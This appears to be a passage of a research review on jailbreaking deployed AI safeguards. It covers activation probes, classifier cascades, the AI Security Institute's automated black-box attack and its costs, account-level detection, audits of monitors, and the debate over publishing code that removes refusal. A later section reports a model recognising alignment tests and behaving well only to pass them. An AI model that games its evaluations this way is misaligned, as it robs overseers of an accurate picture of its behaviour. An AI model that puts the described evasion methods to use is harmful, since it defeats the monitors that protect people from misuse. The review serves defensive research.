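| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online |

Anthropic says it will start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids. It has not published a rule for combining the four scores, and the choice of rule could change a jailbreak's rating. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on capability gain. But asking a model to fix a codebase takes little skill, so the bypass would probably score high on ease. It might count as moderate if the four scores were averaged, but it would count as trivial under a rule that required some capability gain.

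The first criterion also depends on the date, because the capability gain from a given jailbreak falls as widely available models improve, even if the harm an attacker could do with it stays the same. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks has an incentive to choose comparisons that favor it.

### What the activation layer adds

Neither company has published how well its 2026 safeguards would work without the activation classifiers. OpenAI gives recall for its whole monitoring system, and Anthropic reports attacks on Fable 5's safeguards as a whole. In January, Anthropic compared its probe with text classifiers on a fixed set of attacks, but it has published no such comparison for Fable 5.

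OpenAI does not report how much its text and activation classifiers overlap in what they catch. Its first stage escalates anything that either kind of topic classifier flags, so adding an activation classifier can only increase what the stage catches, along with its false alarms. Suppose the text classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and the activation classifier catches 85. Together they catch 90 if the activation classifier finds only conversations that the text classifier also finds, and about 98 if their mistakes are independent. The recall that OpenAI reports is consistent with either outcome.

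A useful test of Anthropic's cascade would send the same attacks to the full cascade and to the second classifier running alone on all traffic, at the same false-alarm rate. The Fable bypass might have shown which stage was weak, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the probe failed to escalate the requests or the second classifier cleared them.

The companies have a reason to withhold some of this information, because an attacker who knew which layer contributed most to blocking would know which one to study. OpenAI says its public summary omits details that attackers could use. A single figure for the gain from activation classifiers would give attackers much less information. The data needed to calculate it probably exist, since the private firms that tested Astra received feedback on the blocking decisions at different stages of the system.

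## Independent attacks on activation monitors and classifiers

Most published tests of the deployed probes come from the companies that built them. Outside researchers have also attacked probes and classifiers, with access ranging from a model's full activations to only whether the system had blocked a message.

### Results by level of access

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) describes two earlier white-box attacks on activation monitors. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues could reliably hide a model's unsafe states from probes that read its activations. In 2025, Gupta and Jenner found that models could learn through further training to evade some of these monitors. Both results matter most for open-weight models.

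*Trojan-Speak* (2026), a study of getting past Constitutional Classifiers by fine-tuning the guarded model, also tried three ways of training Claude Haiku 4.5 to evade an activation probe. The probe's AUC stayed at 0.97 or higher each time. This supports Anthropic's claim that internal representations are hard for an attacker to manipulate, but three fixed strategies are a weak test.

A probe with an AUC of 0.97 can also miss a lot of harmful text. If the scores of harmful and harmless text follow bell curves of equal width, such a probe would catch about 86% of harmful text at a threshold that flags 5.5% of harmless text, roughly the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless text, it would catch about a third of harmful text.

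Blandfort and Graham used ordinary language models with black-box access to attack a probe that followed McKenzie and colleagues' published design for detecting high-stakes conversations. GPT-5 succeeded in 49% of its attempts to write a conversation that a judge model rated high-stakes but the probe did not flag. Three open models succeeded in 4% to 37% of attempts.

GPT-5's success rate rose from 8% in the first batch to 64% in the second half of the run, so feedback mattered a great deal. The attacker got a verdict with reasons on every attempt. A customer of a classifier cascade gets less feedback, because they can't see when a probe escalates a message to the next stage. The study covers one concept and relies on a language model's labels, some of which Blandfort and Graham disagreed with.

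*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated black-box attack that produced universal jailbreaks of two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers, and that this one would have met its bounty programme's bar for a universal jailbreak.

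| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score, no attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| With the attack and basic follow-up prompting | 68% | – |
| Best of 50 tries per question, attack only | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details an answer contained, so they are not attack success rates. The columns don't show which system was stronger, because the averages leave out empty responses and the two systems faced different questions. For both systems, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI's shorter account of the work, getting past the refusals is much easier than beating the classifier.

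Judging by the dates and a citation, the version of Constitutional Classifiers that AISI broke very probably had no probe. Davies and colleagues attacked the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, and they cite the 2025 design, which used separate language models. Anthropic began its trial of the probe-based system on the same model four days later. Cunningham and colleagues call that trial a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without affecting what users see.

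The result therefore doesn't show that probes fail, but it gives no reason to think they would stop the attack, because the attack needed only the system's final decision to block or allow. Adding a probe might make the search longer, but nobody seems to have published how much longer.

Anthropic later ran AISI's attack itself on 25 harmful biology prompts, as reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models answered. The paper calls the target an exchange classifier, a term that fits Anthropic's systems both with and without a probe.

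Zhu and colleagues also weaken an assumption that had reassured defenders, that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance, but the much stronger Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Under AISI's attack, Opus 4.6 lost just 2%. Providers can't rely on a successful jailbreak producing a poor answer, and will probably be even less able to as models improve.

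### Catching an attacker across queries

AISI's result shows that an attack guided only by blocked requests is practical and costs about a twentieth of a cent per query. Davies and colleagues think that better classifiers could make the attack slower and more complicated, but that a provider probably can't prevent it by judging each exchange separately. The attack's weakness is that it needs many queries, many of which the classifier flags.

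AISI ran the attack from accounts that were exempt from bans, so its $330 figure covers the queries but not the cost of staying undetected, which could be far larger.

If the classifier had blocked a tenth of the 660,000 queries (an invented share) and the provider had suspended any account after ten blocks, the attacker would have lost the first account after about 100 queries, or 0.015% of the search. The full search would have triggered 66,000 blocks, so keeping each account to nine or fewer would have taken about 7,300 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would have cost 22 times as much as the queries.

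The same rule would rarely affect an ordinary customer. Anthropic's production system refused 0.05% of queries, so someone who sent 1,000 would get half a block on average. If blocks were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about 2 in 10 billion. But blocks depend on what a person works on. A biologist who had 2% of queries blocked would expect 20 blocks in 1,000 and would almost certainly lose the account. A provider needs a second check before a ban, such as a person or a stronger model that reads the flagged messages together.

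Researchers have studied this approach, called stateful detection, for attacks on other kinds of classifier. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews several versions and their weaknesses. Versions that look for suspicious sequences within one account fail if the attacker uses several accounts. Blacklight avoids that problem by comparing each query with a database of all past queries, but some attacks get past it. Comparing queries by similarity can also flag harmless ones that naturally resemble each other, such as successive stills from a security camera.

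Chat providers face the same difficulties. They also have business accounts that may each carry messages from thousands of people, so a fixed limit on blocked messages would penalize large customers for their size. A limit on the proportion of blocked messages would be fairer, but an attacker could then hide among the customer's ordinary traffic. Providers would probably have to combine several signals, including payment details, timing and the similarity of messages across accounts.

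Activation probes could help identify attackers even when they don't block anything. The provider can see every probe score, while the user sees only the final decision. At the published rates, Anthropic's probe escalates roughly a hundred exchanges for every one the system blocks, and the provider could count those escalations as weak evidence against an account. No published test shows whether these counts would distinguish attackers from chemists with legitimate questions.

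Anthropic already does some monitoring beyond single exchanges. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations and acting against accounts. Anthropic's plan for its stricter deployment standard also includes more powerful classifiers that run offline to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. These can be slower and use more compute than a live safeguard because no user is waiting for the result.

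Offline review still has to be quick, because an attack of 660,000 queries would take about 18 hours at ten queries a second. A weekly review would find it only after it had finished.

Account monitoring also works mainly while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because the search produces blocked queries. A finished universal jailbreak produces few blocks or none, and someone who buys it or finds it online leaves no search to detect. Attackers who prepare jailbreaks on an open-weight model, as Wu and colleagues did, also leave little trace with the provider.

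Once an attacker has a working jailbreak, the provider depends on finding and patching it quickly. A patch makes the attacker search again, which produces more blocked queries that can lead to account bans, so patching and bans strengthen each other. The patch must cover more than one exact prompt, because Zhu and colleagues got 135 working variants from a single run of AISI's attack. But a broad patch can block harmless requests, as Anthropic found when it repaired Fable 5's cyber safeguard.

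How widely a jailbreak has spread affects how urgently it needs patching. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes judging incidents partly by how many people can reproduce the jailbreak, much as Anthropic's severity scale does. It lists patches, broader repairs to the safeguards, identity checks and withdrawal of the model as possible responses.

AISI told both companies about its attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced the attack and developed specific countermeasures, though this took a researcher at one leading company several weeks even with AISI's help. Private disclosure gave the companies time to respond before less careful attackers learned of the method.

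### Auditing what monitors read

Researchers can also look for a monitor's weaknesses by identifying which features of the text or activations determine its decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* did this by altering the internal computations of four small text classifiers. It traced their failures to a small set of neurons that responded to unreliable cues. Readable examples written using those cues also fooled safety monitors about ten times larger. This gives defenders specific faults to repair, but it would also help attackers.

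*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found serious faults in two probes that read different layers of a model. The mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 unaltered harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had altered. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.866 but separated harmful from harmless text with an AUC of only 0.643, so it was largely detecting topics.

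The same study found that a threshold set on one kind of text can fail badly on another. A threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the safety benchmark.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) audited monitors that check text against written rules, for example on privacy or finance. The monitors' accuracy stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with a different one. Some of these monitors never receive the rule, so they could not have used it. One that does receive it identified the governing clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one.

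To rule out other explanations, they built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two cases. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days and another requires it to keep data for at least a year:

| | Data kept for 400 days | Data kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least a year | Compliant | Violation |

The test judges two cases under two rules, and the correct verdict on each case changes with the rule. A monitor that ignores the rule gives each case the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly two of the four judgments right. All the fast detectors in the audit, including the activation probes, failed this kind of test, while models that reasoned step by step passed. This supports leaving the final decision in a cascade to a slower model.

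Sadhu and colleagues also built their own detector from the difference of means, citing the refusal direction as a precursor. It needs only ten labelled pairs and can be refitted when the model changes. But on kinds of text it had not seen, its average AUC was 0.728, the same as that of a simple model that counts words. When used to choose between candidate answers, it raised the share that followed instructions by 5.2 percentage points, but a white-box adaptive attack removed the gain.

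Their main test changed only the text, so it needed no access to the monitors' internals. Interpretability helps more when it makes the monitor itself readable. *GateWatch* (2026) builds probes from a few sparse autoencoder features instead of thousands of raw activation values, and people can inspect these features one by one. An auditor could then see, for example, that a probe meant to detect harm depends on the word "virus". Readable features could reveal a bad probe before release, though they don't make probes harder to evade.

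### Broken, costlier and untested defences

Adaptive attackers have broken probes on open models, a probe design published by McKenzie and colleagues, and the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025. AISI also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, whose larger versions have activation classifiers, but its testers had information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

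The deployed classifiers have become harder to break. People spent thousands of hours attacking the 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers and found one full universal jailbreak, and AISI needed months of research to automate finding one. Attacks can get quicker once the expertise exists. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, an Indian Express report on AISI's red team, describes what appears to be the same test, in which the help obtained consisted of hacking tips.

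The combination that providers rely on, a probe-based cascade with account bans and rapid patching, remains untested against an outsider with ordinary customer accounts. No outside team seems to have published an attack on Google's misuse probes either. Such tests may become rarer, at least before release. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model. AISI could still attack the models after release, but any jailbreak it found would then be available to other attackers until the company patched it.

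## Where researchers disagree about further work

Researchers who accept the same findings about refusal still disagree about what to do next. Part of the disagreement is about whether refusal research led to the classifiers that providers now run. If it did, that is a good reason to fund more of it; otherwise, it needs a different justification.

### Whether the deployed classifiers came from refusal research

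The two main technical papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic and the other by Kramár and colleagues at Google, do not cite the 2024 paper on the refusal direction. Both cite older work, including Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper on probes. Kramár and colleagues write that probing began as a way to diagnose what a network represents, and that a 2023 paper on representation engineering by Andy Zou and others helped adapt it into a safety monitor. They trace the classifier cascade to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 sped up object detection by having a simple first stage reject most candidates.

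Like Anthropic's researchers, Arditi and colleagues cite the 2023 representation-engineering paper and a study by Burns and colleagues of knowledge in models' activations. Their refusal paper does not cite Alain and Bengio. Refusal research and activation monitoring therefore seem to share some origins, rather than one having led to the other.

A reference list can miss influence, though, and the two lines of research share people. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was the main supervisor of the 2024 refusal project and later advised the Gemini probe project. Arthur Conmy, whom Arditi and colleagues thank in their paper, proposed the probe project. Anyone who had seen that a single direction controls refusal in 13 models had good reason to expect that a probe for harmful requests would work. Anthropic also credits its own interpretability research for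 its probes but doesn't say which research. It may mean a 2024 Anthropic study that built classifiers from sparse-autoencoder features, which its technical paper cites.

The case against giving refusal research the credit is stronger. A monitor works only if harmful content is easy to read from activations, and researchers had evidence of that before the refusal paper. Arditi and colleagues credit two earlier groups with finding representations of harmfulness by comparing harmful and harmless inputs. Their own main finding was that removing one direction switches refusal off, and a monitor could work even if that were false.

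Providers also had a reason to build probes regardless of any theory of refusal, because probes need very little computing, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found. The deployed classifiers would almost certainly have been built without refusal research, though perhaps slightly later.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post that Nanda's team published around the start of December 2025, sorts research by its methods and its aims:

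| | Aim: to understand or explain behaviour | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights and activations | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

The team classes misuse probes as "model internals" work because they use activations without trying to explain anything. By that definition, the deployed classifiers are not a success for mechanistic interpretability, even if researchers from that field built them with the same skills. Anthropic's looser use of "interpretability" would include them.

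### Whether knowledge of the mechanism favours attackers

Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, and so can act directly on a finding about its internals. Arditi and colleagues were pessimistic about such models, writing that their findings show "how defenseless current open-source chat models are". The developer also has to choose a defence before release, and attackers can use fine-tuning against even a defence built on the same finding.

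This argument shows that defenders of open-weight models gain little from refusal research, but not that attackers gain much from it. Skilled attackers gained almost nothing over fine-tuning, and nobody has measured the gain for unskilled ones.

The newest closed models can be studied internally only by researchers at the companies that build them, because outsiders, including attackers, lack white-box access. Google DeepMind's team cites this early access as one reason for the success of Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic.

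The team's main example is work by Lindsey's group on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests before the model's release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's group computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to roughly 8%, which gave Anthropic a more informative test.

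This is the same kind of operation as removing the refusal direction, and here it helped the defender. However, the DeepMind team notes in a footnote that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened.

The example also shows how both sides can be right. Attackers can use findings about refusal against open-weight models, while providers have benefited mostly from probes and steering, which draw little on those findings. White-box access gives closed providers an advantage, but the UK AI Security Institute still broke deployed classifiers using only the classifiers' block-or-allow outputs.

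A company that hosts an open-weight model can run probes on its own service because its customers never handle the weights, so the dividing line is also not quite between open and closed models. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on Google's open Gemma-2 9B as well as on Gemini, and said they hoped others would build on the open results.

### Whether mechanistic interpretability is worth its cost

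In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on interpretability. He argued, among other things, that the law requires some decisions to be explainable and that scientists gain little insight from predictions they can't understand. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI models within five to ten years.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that companies and research institutes had spent more than a decade and millions of dollars on the field with "roughly nonexistent" returns. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Another example is a 2023 DeepMind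 study in which researchers worked for months on a 70-billion-parameter model to find a group of components that seemed to perform one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte. They think that compressing a model about a billion times loses the unusual cases, and that the risks lie in those cases.

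Hendrycks and Hiscott do not discuss the refusal direction, but it is a good test of their argument. It consists of only thousands of numbers, yet it predicts what a model with tens of billions of parameters will do when someone removes it. So a short explanation of one narrow behaviour is possible. But the explanation failed where Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect it to. It did not predict that refusals would vanish when the same questions became multiple choice, or that Llama-2 would still follow safety instructions after losing the direction.

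They recommend spending less on mechanistic work, which traces individual parts of a model, and more on representation engineering. Hendrycks has a stake in this recommendation, since he co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering. The article lists robustness to adversarial attacks among that approach's achievements. But circuit breakers, its best-known robustness method, which Hendrycks also co-developed, failed completely under adaptive attack. If a decade of disappointing results counts against mechanistic interpretability, this failure should count against representation engineering too.

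The refusal direction is also closer to the work they recommend than to the work they criticize, because the method used to find it, comparing average activations, belongs to the same family as representation engineering.

### The turn to pragmatic goals

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a milder version of the same conclusion about its own work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it made "significant tactical errors". It had been measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more when it later tried practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and this turned out to be mostly false.

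Hendrycks and Hiscott also rely on DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, so the two critiques are not independent evidence. DeepMind's researchers still use these autoencoders to discover things they did not know to look for.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda argued for tying research to tasks that give clear feedback and connect to a concrete safety goal, which the post calls "proxy tasks". It advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and to limit free exploration, often to about two weeks, before looking for a task that could prove them wrong. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

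The team uses the refusal direction as an example of a claim about mechanism that passes this kind of test. If one direction controls refusal, removing it should jailbreak the model, and it does. The team also asks whether success on a task would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal. For refusal, the answer depends on the goal. Jailbreaking a model is good evidence that the researchers understood something, but poor evidence that anyone can use that understanding to build a better safeguard.

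Some critics think the pragmatic approach would prevent the most valuable discoveries. A commenter on the post argued that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to forecast the uses of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the approach is appealing but calls it "quietly broken". It objects to keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by a chosen downstream measure.

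DeepMind's team concedes that some share of the field should do undirected science, though its members disagree about how much. They argue only that the share is already too large, because researchers enjoy such work. They also admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which weakens the claim. Lindsey takes a middle position based on his experience. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the search.

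The history of the refusal direction does not settle this disagreement. The critics can point out that nobody needed a safeguard in mind to look for the direction. But Panickssery proposed a specific thing to look for, and Arditi and Obeso had initial results the same year, which supports the pragmatists. The history gives little support to a third kind of project, the long attempt to explain everything a model does, because the researchers got their result without attempting that.

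### Where the next effort should go

Researchers could spend the next few years on refusal internals, activation monitors, safeguards around the whole system, or removing dangerous knowledge from models. No published study seems to compare what these would achieve for the same money under adaptive attack. The arguments for each therefore rest on separate results, mostly from people who work on the method they favour.

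The best reason to keep studying refusal internals is that models will continue to rely on trained refusal, and a developer who knows which signals it depends on can look for failures before release. Coalson and Hong's work on models that learn several refusal signals is an example. The main objection is that researchers have used this knowledge much more often to explain failures that other people had found than to predict new ones. Refusal research would be easier to justify as a defence if someone used it to predict a new kind of jailbreak against a current closed model, and then fixed the weakness before testing.

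Activation monitors have the clearest record of use, and both companies have specific plans for improving them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signal to guide the model as it writes, and training models not to disguise their answers. Kramár and colleagues want probes that read outputs, and tests in areas other than cyberattacks.

Better probe designs may not add much more. On public data sets, Kramár and colleagues' best designs had a median AUC about three points higher than ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for training a linear probe. They also found that picking the best of 100 training runs gained about one point. The harder problems are unfamiliar inputs and attackers who adapt. They accept that their techniques do little about adaptive attackers.

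That admission is the best argument for system-level safeguards, such as limits on accounts, quick patches and review of activity across many messages. Kramár and colleagues present their probes as a supplement to such measures. But account monitoring does little against a finished jailbreak and does nothing to protect a downloaded model.

Of the four, only removing dangerous knowledge could still work after an attacker has obtained the weights and removed refusal. Hendrycks and Hiscott list making models "unlearn" such knowledge as one of the achievements of representation engineering. The evidence favours filtering the training data over unlearning, because filtered models withstood far longer fine-tuning than models trained to suppress what they already knew.

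Filtering suits biology better than hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing enough of that knowledge to stop an attacker would probably also make the model worse at writing and checking code, which is much of what customers pay for.

For closed models, further research would probably do the most good by testing monitors and account-level detection together against attackers with ordinary accounts. For open models, filtering is the better focus, especially in biology. Studying refusal internals is a less promising route to safeguards than either of these. The case for studying them as basic science is stronger, because researchers can check explanations of refusal more easily than explanations of almost any other behaviour.

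### Publishing a way to remove refusal

Arditi and colleagues published their method and code in 2024. They wrote that anyone working on jailbreaking has to ask whether the work makes new harms possible, and gave three reasons for thinking theirs added little risk. People already knew how to jailbreak open weights by fine-tuning. The misuse risk from the models of the time seemed relatively low. And researchers and policymakers needed to know that current safeguards were "insufficient to prevent the misuse of open-source LLMs" before more capable models arrived.

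Later measurements support the first reason as it applies to skilled users. The second was explicitly a judgement about the models of 2024, and Arditi and colleagues warned that the risk could become significant in the near future. The newest open models can do more once they stop refusing, so anyone who publishes a better removal method now can't simply reuse that judgement.

Opponents of publication could accept all this and still object to the release of working code. A paper describing the finding would have informed the debate about open releases without it. The code also saved effort for people who wanted models with refusal removed, and others later built fully automated tools. The paper's ethics discussion does not consider publishing the finding without the code. Telling developers first, as the AI Security Institute did with its attack on closed classifiers, would not have fixed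 the problem, because nobody can patch weights that people have already downloaded.

Withholding the code would probably not have delayed others for long. Panickssery's proposal and the first experiments on Llama-2 had been public since 2023. Arditi and colleagues also list three other groups that had found ways to weaken refusal or other safety behaviour by removing selected neurons or adding vectors to a model's activations. Their method was simpler and less damaging than at least some of these, but a competent team could have reproduced it from a short description.

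Nobody outside the project seems to have published an assessment of whether the release did more good than harm. Google DeepMind's post describes the paper as good research, but Nanda supervised the paper. Other researchers have shown their views mainly through how they used the result. Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues built training defences on it, which required the finding to be public. FAR.AI included refusal removal in a toolkit that lets developers test a model without its safeguards. These are real benefits, although no developer has reported using the defences in a product.

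The harm from publishing this method is harder to measure. Nobody has counted the unskilled people who made or used models with their refusals removed only because it was published, so the claim that publication was harmless is still an estimate by the people who published it.
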